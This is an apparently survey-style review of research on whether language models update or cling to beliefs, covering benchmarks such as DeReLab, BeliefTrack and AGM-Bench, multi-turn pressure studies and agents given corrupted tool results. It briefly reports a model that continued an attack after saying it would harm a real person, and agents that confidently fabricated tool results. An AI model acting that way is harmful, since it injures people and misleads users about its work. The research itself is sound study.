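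Every model eventually stopped affirming some fact, either by endorsing the falsehood or by suspending judgement. Appeals to the relationship were enough to persuade the eight models available in October 2025, usually within three to eight turns. Some of their successors, tested in February 2026, were harder to persuade, and the most resistant gave in only when the researchers criticised how the models were arguing.

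Sokol and colleagues did not count a model as giving way if it only disclaimed certainty, since "I can't be certain, but 2 + 2 = 4" still affirms the sum. The MADS does not need this distinction, because the interviewer already takes the delusion to be false and any movement away from it looks like progress. An interview for models must also include beliefs the model is right to keep. Otherwise, a model that abandons arithmetic under pressure will score as the most flexible.

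The results don't show how often models give way, because a model counted as giving way if it did so in just one of five runs. The researchers also didn't try the same script on people. Some models may have been playing along, since the prompts demanded a plain statement without caveats. Still, getting a model to admit it could be wrong was a step in persuading it, so asking whether a belief could be mistaken may change the belief the tester wants to measure. Asking in a separate copy of the conversation is safer.

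A model can also describe its own error very well without judging any better. Lee (*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, 2026) gave six models three short handwritten answers about happiness and asked them to match the answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, and several models usually attributed it to an adult. Lee then revealed the right answers and asked the models to explain their choices. The table shows the models' accuracy and confidence when they saw only the texts, alongside how many explanations contained a word such as "stereotype" or "stereotyping".

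| Model | Correct matches | Average confidence | Explanations mentioning stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

DeepSeek V4 named the bias far more often than any other model, yet it was the least accurate and the most confident. Guessing would have given 33% accuracy. DeepSeek V4's larger number of mistakes can't fully explain how often it named the bias, because GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate and hardly ever mentioned stereotypes. GPT-4o's results also show that models that named the bias more often weren't always less accurate. A model's statements about its bias weren't a reliable guide to how biased it was.

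Each explanation came at the end of its session, so DeepSeek V4 had no chance to apply what it had said. Lee also used only three texts, and counting a word can't show whether a model was blaming itself. But in another version of the task, Lee told the models beforehand that writers may adapt their style to their audience. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63% to 84%, while DeepSeek V4's went from 23% to 18%, a drop that could be chance. So the hint didn't help DeepSeek V4, even though it had been able to name the bias at the end of a session.

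Asking for a number, as Waller and colleagues did, would not solve the problem. In Lee's experiment, three models were more confident when they were wrong. Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and the difference was small.

### Checking the answer against behaviour

A model can easily say "I could be wrong" whether or not it would revise the belief. Suppose that 98% of models that would revise a belief say this, and 95% of models that would not revise it also do. If a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is inflexible, hearing the admission lowers that only to 49%. To learn more, the tester has to see whether the model revises the same belief.

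Clinicians call this gap between words and actions double bookkeeping. Bortolotti and Miyazono mention a man who said the hospital nurses wanted to poison him but still ate the food they gave him. Mythos 5 did something similar when it wrote that an attack would harm a real person and then continued the attack.

To check the belief about the year, the tester can go back to the conversation as it was before the interview and supply the evidence the model said would convince it, such as real search results from November 2025. The tester then sets a task that depends on the date without asking for it, such as whether a traveller can still use a passport that expires in March 2025. Suppose 90% of flexible models and 10% of inflexible ones now answer that the passport has expired. A correct answer would then lower the chance that the model is inflexible from 50% to 10%.

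The tester also needs a case in which the model should keep its answer. For example, an unsigned note claiming that the year is 2031 should not change the answer about the passport. The tester can try out the whole procedure on models that researchers have deliberately given a false belief, because it is known in advance what the interview should find. If a model says it will accept the search results but still calls the passport valid, its chain of thought may show whether it overlooked them or explained them away.

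## DeReLab: whether models give up a conclusion when evidence defeats it

Deciding whether a model should have changed its mind about the year requires judging how strong each piece of evidence was, and people can disagree about that. DeReLab, a benchmark from August 2026, avoids this disagreement by using invented objects and stated rules, so a program can work out the right answer after every new fact. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, used it to test whether language models drop a conclusion once evidence defeats it.

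### A conversation about a Zibber

The rules are defaults, which normally hold but allow exceptions. It is reasonable to conclude from the default "birds fly" that a particular bird flies, and just as reasonable to withdraw the conclusion on learning that the bird is a penguin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes such arguments as rationally compelling but not deductively valid. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) had already tested 28 models on a list of 20 problems about defaults. The DeReLab software generates new problems on demand and reveals the facts one at a time.

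The objects have made-up names, so a model can't fall back on what it knows about penguins. Here is a short example in the style of the benchmark. The Zibber is a tool. Tools are generally made of titanium, titanium objects are generally waterproof, and waterproof objects are generally used outdoors. The model has to say whether the Zibber is used outdoors, and may answer "yes", "no" or "unknown". The rules lead to "yes". New facts then arrive:

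| New fact | Answer counted as right | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The Zibber is made of titanium. | Yes | Strengthening |
| The Zibber is red. | Yes | No effect |
| The Zibber is an exception to the rule that titanium objects are waterproof. | No | Weakening |
| The Zibber is not heavy. | No | No effect |

After each fact, the model answers one question about the conclusion and one about the effect of that fact. A program determines the right answers by treating the rules and facts as a network of links and checking whether a path still leads from the Zibber to outdoor use. When two links conflict, the program follows the more specific one, so a fact about the Zibber itself overrides a rule about tools in general. Some conversations also quote two experts who contradict each other, and the model is told at the start which of them is more reliable.

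A second type of conversation, called inheritance, uses categories instead of chains of properties. If Atools normally have some property, each kind of Atool does too, unless a fact blocks it for that kind. In these conversations, the model answers only the question about the conclusion. The whole benchmark has 900 conversations and 18,390 question turns, split between easy and hard versions. The chains in the hard default conversations are 10 to 20 properties long.

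### The bias gap

Sadhu and colleagues look at turns where the model's previous answer was "yes" and compare two kinds of new fact:

Bias gap = accuracy on supporting updates − accuracy on defeating updates

In the example, the titanium fact is a supporting update and the exception is a defeating one. A model that handles both equally well has a gap of 0. Sadhu and colleagues interpret a positive gap as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that agrees with a belief and resist evidence that doesn't.

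The researchers tested nine models, one of them with and without extended thinking, its reasoning mode. The Gemma models come from Google and the Llama models from Meta. Gemma-4-MoE uses only part of its network for each word it processes.

| Model | Right after support (default) | Right after defeat (default) | Gap (default) | Gap (inheritance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 0.94 | 0.25 |
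| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 97.8% | 38.1% | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3% | 54.9% | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 95.0% | 86.8% | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-4-MoE | 95.4% | 96.1% | −0.01 | 0.31 |

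Sadhu and colleagues could test 19 of the 20 gaps in the table for statistical significance. The exception was GPT-5-mini in the inheritance conversations, where it made no mistakes on supporting updates, which left their other measure, an odds ratio, undefined. Of the 19 gaps, 17 were significant. One of those was only 0.01, for Qwen3-32B with thinking, so a statistically significant gap here can be too small to matter.

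The scores are at least stable. Sadhu and colleagues generated 20 new sets of easy conversations and ran eight of the models on each, and no set gave reliably higher or lower scores than the others. GPT-5.1 revised correctly on only 3.5% of defeating updates, and that result isn't due to a few odd conversations.

### A preference for "yes" would look the same

In both halves of the bias gap, the right answer before the update is "yes". It is still "yes" after a supporting update, but not after a defeating one. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore be right on every supporting update and wrong on every defeating one, giving it a gap of 1 even if it held no belief about the Zibber.

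The obvious remedy is a mirrored condition, in which the model has said "no" and then receives evidence for "yes", but DeReLab doesn't have one. In the appendix, Sadhu and colleagues sort every turn by the model's previous answer and the effect of the new fact. Turns where a supporting fact follows a "no" go into a leftover group that they exclude from all analyses. They keep some turns that start from "no", but only those where the new fact changes nothing.

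Two hypothetical models illustrate what the mirrored condition would add. The first is biased toward its previous answer and keeps it on 60% of the turns where it should change it. The second is not influenced by its previous answer, but it answers "yes" on 60% of the turns where the right answer is "no".

| | Clings to its last answer | Leans towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Said "yes", new fact supports "yes" | 100% right | 100% right |
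| Said "yes", new fact supports "no" | 40% right | 40% right |
| Gap starting from "yes" | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Said "no", new fact supports "no" | 100% right | 40% right |
| Said "no", new fact supports "yes" | 40% right | 100% right |
| Gap starting from "no" | 0.6 | −0.6 |

The published gap is the same for both models, and they differ only in the bottom half of the table. A tester could also reword the question so that the right first answer is "no", for instance by asking whether the Zibber stays indoors. A model that always says "yes" would then get the first answer wrong.

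Models don't necessarily lean towards "yes", as people tend to in surveys. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on questions about legal texts, worded either as a neutral choice ("valid" or "void") or as a yes-or-no question. In English, the yes-or-no wording raised the number of answers on the "no" side by between 31% and 203%. Four of the five models leaned towards "no" even when the question was whether they disagreed, so that "no" meant agreement. If the models in DeReLab had the same bias towards "no", it would raise their accuracy on defeating updates, and the bias gap would understate their resistance. But only Llama-3.1-8B appears in both papers, and Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish, so the effect of the answer words has to be measured for each model and each format.

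### When "unknown" is a fair answer

GPT-5-mini labelled 95.4% of the defeating updates as weakening, but it answered the question about the conclusion correctly on only 20.3% of them. Sadhu and colleagues call this "know-but-don't-output" because, in their account, the model recognises that the fact weakens the conclusion and still answers "yes". Some of the wrong answers may instead have been "unknown" where the benchmark expected "no", and in those cases the model would have given up its conclusion.

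"Unknown" is a sensible answer about the Zibber. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways to defeat an argument (summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion, for example a report that nobody ever takes the Zibber out of the workshop. An undercutting defeater is only a reason to doubt that the usual connection between premise and conclusion holds in this case. The fact that the Zibber is an exception to the rule about titanium is an undercutting defeater. It removes the grounds for thinking the Zibber is waterproof, and so for thinking people use it outdoors, but it gives no reason to think they don't.

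The DeReLab software doesn't make this distinction. It randomly words a defeating fact as either an exception or a flat denial ("The Zibber is not waterproof"), and the official answer is the same for both. Even the flat denial doesn't settle the question, since people use plenty of things outdoors that aren't waterproof.

The official answer is also not quite certain. Sadhu and colleagues describe the correct revision as a move from "yes" to "no". Their published pseudocode, followed literally, returns "unknown" when the break comes earlier in the chain than the property in question, but a separate rule for such chains, described only in words, may override that. Under either reading, a model can abandon "yes" and still be marked wrong.

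The instructions to the models make this more likely in the default reasoning conversations than in the inheritance ones. The inheritance prompt explains that "no" means a fact has explicitly blocked the property and "unknown" means the model can't tell. The default reasoning prompt lists the three words without explaining when to use them. GPT-5-mini was right on 99.7% of defeating updates in the inheritance conversations and 20.3% in the default reasoning ones. Sadhu and colleagues think default reasoning produces larger gaps because its updates are more varied, with experts who disagree and irrelevant facts that sound relevant. That may be part of the reason, but variety alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

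Two other figures suggest that GPT-5-mini did change its answer. Sadhu and colleagues measured anchoring, the share of cases in which the right answer changed between the start and the end but the model finished on its original, now wrong, answer. In default reasoning this was 2% for GPT-5-mini and 43% for GPT-5.1. The second figure is the number of supporting updates. A supporting fact that arrives after a defeat counts toward the bias gap only if the model is still saying "yes", so a model that never stops saying "yes" should have more of these updates. GPT-5.1 had 1,270 and GPT-5-mini had 799, fewer even than the 849 for Qwen3-32B with thinking, which usually revised correctly. So GPT-5.1 probably did stick to "yes", while GPT-5-mini probably switched to "unknown" much of the time. Counting each model's wrong answers by type would show whether this is right.

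The correct answer in default reasoning is partly a matter of convention. The question types in DeReLab come from a list of problems that the computer scientist Vladimir Lifschitz drew up in the late 1980s. According to *Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems*, he compiled it because rival formal systems led to different default conclusions, and it was unsettled which were right. That study compared people's answers with the list's answers. Nobody has done this for DeReLab, so we don't know how many people would answer "unknown" in the Zibber's case.

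### Asking the two questions in the other order

In the standard format, the model says whether the conclusion holds before it labels the effect of the new fact. Sadhu and colleagues saw that this order might inflate scores on the labels, because a model that has just changed its answer from "yes" to "no" can infer that the fact must have weakened the conclusion. They therefore reran six models on the default conversations with the effect question first.

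| Model | Gap, usual order | Gap, reversed | Weakening labelled correctly, usual order | Weakening labelled correctly, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.09 | 0.08 | 97% | 26% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.08 | 0.11 | 89% | 21% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 0.82 | 80% | 41% |
| Gemma-4-MoE | −0.01 | 0.26 | 73% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.31 | 67% | 53% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0% | 35% |

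Five of the six models in this rerun became much worse at recognising a weakening fact. The exception, Gemma-4-E4B, had hardly managed to use the labels in the usual order. Most of the models' apparent understanding of the evidence therefore depended on having answered the other question first. The rerun included neither GPT model, so it didn't test GPT-5-mini, which had the widest split between its labels and its answers. If GPT-5-mini had just changed its answer from "yes" to "unknown", it too could have worked out from that change that the fact was a weakening one.

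The bias gap stayed about the same or grew when the question order was reversed. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that question order does not produce the gap, which seems right for the group as a whole but can be badly misleading for a single model. Gemma-4-MoE had no gap in the usual order and a gap of 0.26 in the reversed order, with the same rules and facts. A tester who had run only the usual order would have reported that this model updates without bias.

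Sadhu and colleagues suggest that answering the question about the conclusion first leads the model to work through the rules, which helps with both answers. If so, part of the gap reflects how much a model reasons before it replies, as the results for extended thinking also suggest.

### What extended thinking changed

Qwen3-32B can run with or without extended thinking, so comparing the two modes holds the underlying model fixed. In default reasoning, thinking cut its gap from 0.67 to 0.01 and its anchoring from 48% to 3%. Accuracy on defeating updates rose from 30.7% to 87.3%. Accuracy on the easier supporting updates fell from 97.6% to 88.1%, and this drop accounts for about a seventh of the reduction in the gap. A model can have a gap near zero and still make a fair number of errors, if its error rates on the two kinds of update are similar.

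Sadhu and colleagues told all the models to output only the answer word. Without thinking, a model had to determine in one step whether a chain of up to 20 properties was still intact. A model that can't do this may repeat its last answer, which will look like stubbornness. The tree-shaped inheritance conversations give some direct evidence that distance matters. For five models, the probability given to the right answer fell by about 4 to 7 percentage points for each extra step between the new fact and the object in question. GPT-5.1 showed no such decline, so this difficulty probably doesn't explain its gap.

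The result for Qwen3-32B is mildly reassuring about reasoning models. A longer chain of thought nearly always helped the model follow the evidence, though it could have given it more room for excuses. But this is one model, tested on problems where it had nothing at stake and no reason to doubt the facts. Gemini 3 also reasoned before answering, but used its reasoning to find supposed signs of forgery in genuine images.

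### Next to the BADE task

In DeReLab, as in the BADE task, respondents receive facts they have no reason to distrust and give a new answer after each one. DeReLab has the advantage of an official right answer at every turn, which Jenny's story lacks.

DeReLab's marks miss partial changes in belief that a BADE rating would show, such as a reader lowering the exam explanation from 8 to 5 in response to the evidence. A model whose confidence in "yes" drops from 95% to 55% still answers "yes", so it gets the same mark as a model that ignored the fact. The right comparison with a BADE rating would be the probability the model gives to each answer, which Sadhu and colleagues analysed for the tree conversations but did not use in the bias gap.

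DeReLab is better protected than the BADE test against respondents who change their answer out of habit. BADE has a modest safeguard. In the version that *COVID-19 conspiracy ideation is associated with the delusion proneness trait* describes, the true interpretation is obvious from the first statement in 6 of the 30 scenarios, so that people can't fall into a fixed pattern. DeReLab mixes irrelevant facts into its conversations throughout. In the easy tree conversations, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer after 36% of the irrelevant facts, and GPT-5.1 after 0.9%. The bias gap excludes these turns, so it has to be read alongside these error rates.

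Neither test records the model's reasons, and DeReLab's prompt forbids the model to give any. If a model still says that the Zibber is used outdoors after learning about the exception, it may have lost track of the chain, be repeating its earlier answer, or tend to say "yes". It may also have reasoned that this Zibber must have a waterproof coating. Only that reasoning explains the evidence away, but the model's answer is the same in every case.

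Even with the reasons recorded, the bias gap would leave out the turns that matter most for self-sealing reasoning, where a model that has already resisted one contrary fact meets another. Once a chain is broken, a further defeating fact counts as having "no effect", because there is nothing left to defeat. If the model is still saying "yes" at that point in a default conversation, the turn is in the excluded group. A tester could still use these turns to count how often a model that kept "yes" after the first defeat also kept it after the second. With a thinking model, the tester could also choose the next fact to counter the excuse in its chain of thought, as with Jenny's exam.

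## Support withdrawal: whether models keep a conclusion that is still justified

A model that abandoned its conclusion whenever it received new information would look ideal on the standard BADE scenarios and would never show a positive bias gap in DeReLab. A test therefore also needs warranted holds, which are items where the model should keep its conclusion. A model that always changes its answer scores 100% if every item calls for a new answer, but 50% if half the items are warranted holds. A model that never changes its answer also scores 50% on the second test.

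A model can easily keep its answer when a new fact is irrelevant, but this is harder when one reason for the answer is removed and another remains, because the model has to check whether the remaining reason is enough. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) notes that two earlier benchmarks, ReviseQA and DeltaLogic, left this case out. In both, the right answer changed whenever the tester removed a supporting premise.

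### One reason withdrawn, another left

Park and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, built a test in which a model chooses among three candidates with scores of 7 for A, 9 for B and 5 for C. The rule is to choose whoever has priority or, if nobody does, whoever has the highest score. The model is told that B has priority, so it should choose B. The tester then withdraws that statement and asks again. B is still the right choice because it has the highest score. In the matching item, A has 9 and B has 7, so the same withdrawal makes A the right choice.

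The researchers gave the task to ten open-weight models. Almost all the first answers were right. After the withdrawal, the models were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. When they wrote a short chain of thought before answering, the figures were 91.8% and 74.5%.

Few of the models were anywhere near the 46.7% average:

| Model | Should stay | Should change | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
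|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.2% | 98.9% | 60.6% | 99.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4% | 92.6% | 9.0% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.1% | 100% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Gemma3-4B | 61.7% | 55.8% | 97.5% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.8% | 100% | 98.3% | 100% |

OLMo-3-7B's scores without reasoning are almost exactly what a model would get by eliminating B and choosing the better of the other two. Models sometimes do this in their written reasoning. In one item, candidate S lost priority but still had the highest score, 837. Gemma3-12B and Gemma3-27B stated the rule correctly, then chose X for having "the highest score at 774". They seem to have read the withdrawal of S's priority as the withdrawal of S itself. So some of the errors on this task may come from misreading the message, much as some people misunderstand the beads task.

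A short chain of thought fixed the problem in Qwen3-14B but hardly helped Mistral-7B. With reasoning, Gemma3-4B made the opposite mistake and nearly always kept B, often even when A had the higher score.

The other three datasets don't involve choosing a candidate, so models can't misread them in the same way. In bAbI, Mary goes to the kitchen and then to the garden, so she is still in the garden if the tester withdraws the report that she went to the kitchen. In FOLIO, Milo is an animal because he is a cat, and the tester withdraws an irrelevant premise about somebody else. In ProofWriter, blue people are quiet, kind people are quiet, and Anne is both blue and kind. If the tester withdraws only the fact that she is blue, she is still quiet because she is kind.

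| Dataset | First answer right | Should stay | Should change | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

Models again did worse on the holds in FOLIO and ProofWriter, but when the answer changes in these two datasets, the new answer is always "unknown". A model that says "unknown" after every withdrawal therefore gets every change right and every hold wrong. The marking also covers only the answer after the withdrawal, so a model that wrongly began with "unknown" and then repeated it gets credit for a change it never made. This probably explains why models were right more often after a change in FOLIO than at the start. The FOLIO test items also come from only 24 original problems. In bAbI,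 where the new answer is a definite place, models without reasoning did slightly worse on the changes than on the holds.

Instructions helped little in a trial with five models. Telling the models to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy on holds by an average of 3.2 percentage points, and a general request to be careful raised it by 1.4. One instruction read: "Do not change an answer merely because a withdrawal occurred."

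Fine-tuning worked much better. Training the same five models on a dataset raised their accuracy on its holds by 31.5 to 53.2 points on average, and also raised their accuracy on changes. But training on the priority task alone raised accuracy on the other datasets' holds by only 2 to 6 points, and Llama-3.1-8B got 11 points worse on FOLIO, so the models may have learned mainly how to do each task.

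### The library that might close

An earlier study, *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite fault. It introduced the Belief-R dataset, which adapts an experiment that the psychologist Ruth Byrne published in 1989. For example, a model is told that if a woman has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to finish. The model should conclude that she will study late.

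The tester then adds another statement. In "update" items, it might be "If the library stays open, she will study late." This suggests that the library might close, so the right answer becomes that she may or may not study late. In "maintain" items, it might be "If she has textbooks to read, she will study late." This only adds another reason to study late, so the conclusion still holds.

| Model | Update items right | Maintain items right | Average |
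|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 11.0% | 92.1% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16.8% | 86.7% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 19.7% | 82.7% | 51.2% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 35.4% | 36.6% | 36.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.5% | 55.2% | 34.9% |

Wilie and colleagues report that models that are better at updating their conclusions tend to be worse at maintaining them. The average scores are also weak, given that a model that never changed its answer would score 50%. Asking for a chain of thought made little difference overall.

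The evidence that these models are inflexible is weaker than it looks, because a model that applied strict logic would seem to have failed to update. The models are asked what "necessarily" follows from the statements. In classical logic, it still follows that she will study late, since the remark about the library doesn't cancel the first rule. But the official answers come from human annotators, who read the remark as an extra condition, and the researchers kept only items on which at least four of five annotators agreed.

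The direction of the error also varied within the dataset. Some items run the first inference backwards, from "she will not study late" to "she has no essay to finish". On these, the models did much worse at maintaining their conclusions than at updating them.

### Staying, updating and ignoring noise

Belief-R and the KAIST test each score one answer after one change. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark, BeliefTrack, to follow a model's beliefs over many turns. After each piece of evidence, the model lists every hypothesis that is still possible, and a program checks the list. One version adapts Wason's number puzzle. In the other, the model looks for the fault in an electrical circuit that would explain a series of readings.

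The researchers count three kinds of failure:

- **Failed stay:** the new evidence is redundant, so the correct list is the same as before, but the model gives a different one.
- **Failed update:** the tester corrects an earlier piece of evidence, and the model doesn't arrive at the new correct list.
- **Failed isolation:** the model gives the correct list normally, but not when the tester adds an irrelevant remark, such as an appeal to authority.

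A correction can be hard for a model to handle because it may bring back a hypothesis the model has already ruled out. Suppose the tester says that 3, 8, 1 does not fit the hidden rule. This rules out "the sum is greater than 10" but not "the numbers increase". If the tester then says that 3, 8, 1 does fit, the sum rule becomes possible again and the increasing rule is ruled out. When the researchers asked models to rank the hypotheses, those that a correction should have restored often stayed near the bottom.

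The table gives failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B. The trained version learned by reinforcement learning on the number puzzle alone, with rewards for lists that overlapped with the correct one.

| Task and condition | Failed stay | Failed update | Failed isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzle, original model | 47.0% | 60.0% | 83.7% |
| Number puzzle, detailed instructions | 49.0% | 69.0% | 81.4% |
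| Number puzzle, trained model | 6.0% | 8.0% | 18.6% |
| Circuits, original model | 43.2% | 62.7% | 95.4% |
| Circuits, detailed instructions | 47.4% | 63.5% | 81.4% |
| Circuits, trained model | 20.0% | 21.4% | 34.9% |

These rates are high partly because the model had three attempts at each item and failed the item if any attempt was wrong. If the attempts were independent, a failed-stay rate of 47% would mean an error in about 19% of attempts, and a failed-update rate of 60% would mean about 26%. "Failed stay" is slightly misleading, because it includes models that never had the correct list.

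As in the KAIST study, training helped much more than instructions, which had little effect. But the training carried over to other tasks much better here. Practice with number rules roughly halved the failed stays on circuits and cut the failed updates by two thirds. It also made the model better at ignoring irrelevant remarks, which it had never seen in training. This transfer may have been stronger because the KAIST models learned only from correct final answers, while this model was rewarded for responses it had generated itself.

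### Rationality postulates

The best-known theory of which beliefs a rational person should give up is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It consists of rules called postulates. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, points out that these postulates describe rational revision, so examples of people breaking them don't refute the theory.

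*AGM-Bench* (2026) tests seven language models on six of these postulates in 2,400 invented scenarios. To see what the postulates require, suppose someone believes that a café is open, that Anna is working there today, and that the café takes cards.

| Postulate | In plain words | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Believe the new information. | Told that Anna is off today, they still think she is working. |
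| Consistency | Don't believe contradictory things. | They think Anna is both off and working. |
| Inclusion | Add only what follows from the old beliefs and the new information. | Told that the café has a new sign, they decide it has a new owner. |
| Vacuity | If the new information fits the old beliefs, keep them all. | Told about the sign, they stop believing that Anna is working. |
| Extensionality | Ignore differences in wording. | They react differently to "Anna is off" and "Anna is not working". |
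| Preservation | Leave unrelated beliefs alone. | Told that Anna is off, they stop believing that the café takes cards. |

All seven models usually satisfied Success and Consistency but systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation. They accepted the new information but changed too many of their other beliefs. When a scenario called for several revisions in a row, the same models also kept information that the tester had retracted. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were better than ordinary chat models at single revisions but got worse faster as revisions accumulated. Both are old by now, and newer reasoning models may do better.

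A high score on Success can mean that a model accepts evidence too readily. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, recounts the objection that AGM revision always accepts new information. This postulate would have required Gemini 3 to believe Karpathy's first article at once, but also to believe a forged one. Some later theories drop Success for this reason. A test for self-sealing reasoning needs a standard that lets a model reject evidence on good grounds.

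### Yielding to pressure

Sokol and colleagues eventually got every model they tested to stop affirming at least one well-established fact, using little more than friendliness and argument. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, measured how often models abandon correct answers to ordinary exam-style questions. Whenever one of nine reasoning models answered correctly, they followed up with eight challenges in random order. These included asking whether it was sure, suggesting a wrong answer, insulting it, and saying that most people disagreed.

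Eight of the nine models were more consistent than GPT-4o, an older model without such reasoning, but they varied widely. Claude 4.5 abandoned its right answer at least once on 347 of 664 questions (52%), DeepSeek-R1 on 260 of 643 (40%), and GPT-OSS-120B on 30 of 621 (5%). In many of these cases, the model returned to the right answer a few turns later.

Suggesting a specific wrong answer was among the most effective challenges for every model. Claiming to be an expert was the least effective overall, whereas appeals to authority were the most damaging in BeliefTrack. The two studies used different models and tasks, so neither result reliably predicts which challenges will sway another model.

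Li and colleagues challenged only correct answers, so keeping the answer was warranted in every case. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. We can tell from their results which models yield, but not whether the firmest ones would respond to good evidence.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Belief?*, found that 82.5% of the belief changes in Llama 3.2-3B, the smallest of six models, came at the first attempt to persuade it. Asking the models to state their confidence made them change their beliefs sooner, which is another reason to ask the clinical interview's questions in a separate copy of the conversation.

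### Stubborn and oversensitive at once

The same model can favor its first answer too strongly and also give too much weight to criticism. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) separated the two tendencies in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it another model's answer and accuracy. The other model was fictional, so they could set both freely. They showed Gemma its first answer in half the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

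Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. Showing the first answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it, even when the adviser's answer was hidden and Gemma had no new information. Copying alone doesn't explain this, because in a separate, much easier task, Gemma usually corrected a wrong answer that was presented as its own.

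Disagreement had too much influence. Suppose the model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

so it should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, that would take it down to about 0.37, and the model would switch. When the adviser agreed, by contrast, its confidence rose by only about 10% more than it should have.

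With two options, the model should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. The table compares this rule with what Gemma did when it couldn't see its first answer.

| Adviser's accuracy | Should switch if confidence is below | Usually switched if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser that is right half the time on a two-way question provides no useful information, so Gemma should have ignored it. Instead, Gemma usually changed its answer unless it was more than 77% confident. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o and o1-preview, like Gemma, were more likely to keep an answer when it was visible to them, and that GPT-4o also overreacted to disagreement.

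A tester can therefore make a model look more stubborn by leaving its earlier answers in the conversation, or more suggestible by hiding them. DeReLab and the KAIST test both leave the earlier answers visible.

### One bad tool result

Agents get much of their evidence from tools, and some of it is wrong. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* (2026) took runs in which agents had answered a factual question correctly, replaced one important tool result with a corrupted one, and let the agents continue with working tools. The experiment covered 3,175 runs with three models. The agents still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the runs that were judged, and in 54.8% they did so without ever acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong.

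GPT-4.1 recovered in 94–98% of cases, depending on the kind of corruption, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71–78%. Agents often detected missing or obviously irrelevant evidence, but usually not fluent but wrong evidence. The high recovery rate does not prove that later evidence changed the agents' answers, since some of the answers may have been learned in training. Later evidence could also have changed an answer without the agent saying so. A test that counted only explicit revisions would miss most of these recoveries.

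Other experiments are less reassuring about recovery. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents recovered correctly from tool failures in only 19–68% of runs, and in 6–26% they confidently made up a result. These fabrications usually began when an agent accepted the faulty data as soon as it received it. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents noticed something was wrong 91.3% of the time when the tool returned an error, but only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. Reasoning versions of the models noticed fewer failures than the ordinary versions.

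Models can also lose a correct belief by trusting a tool too much. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds that tool results help models when their beliefs are weak but can overwrite strong, correct ones. Most of the harm occurs when the model already had better grounds for its answer than the tool could provide.

### Too little change or too much?

When something openly casts doubt on an answer, models seem to err more often by revising too much than by revising too little. They dropped justified answers when a tester withdrew one of the supporting reasons, when an adviser with chance-level accuracy disagreed, and when a user objected without giving a reason. They also trusted their tools too much.

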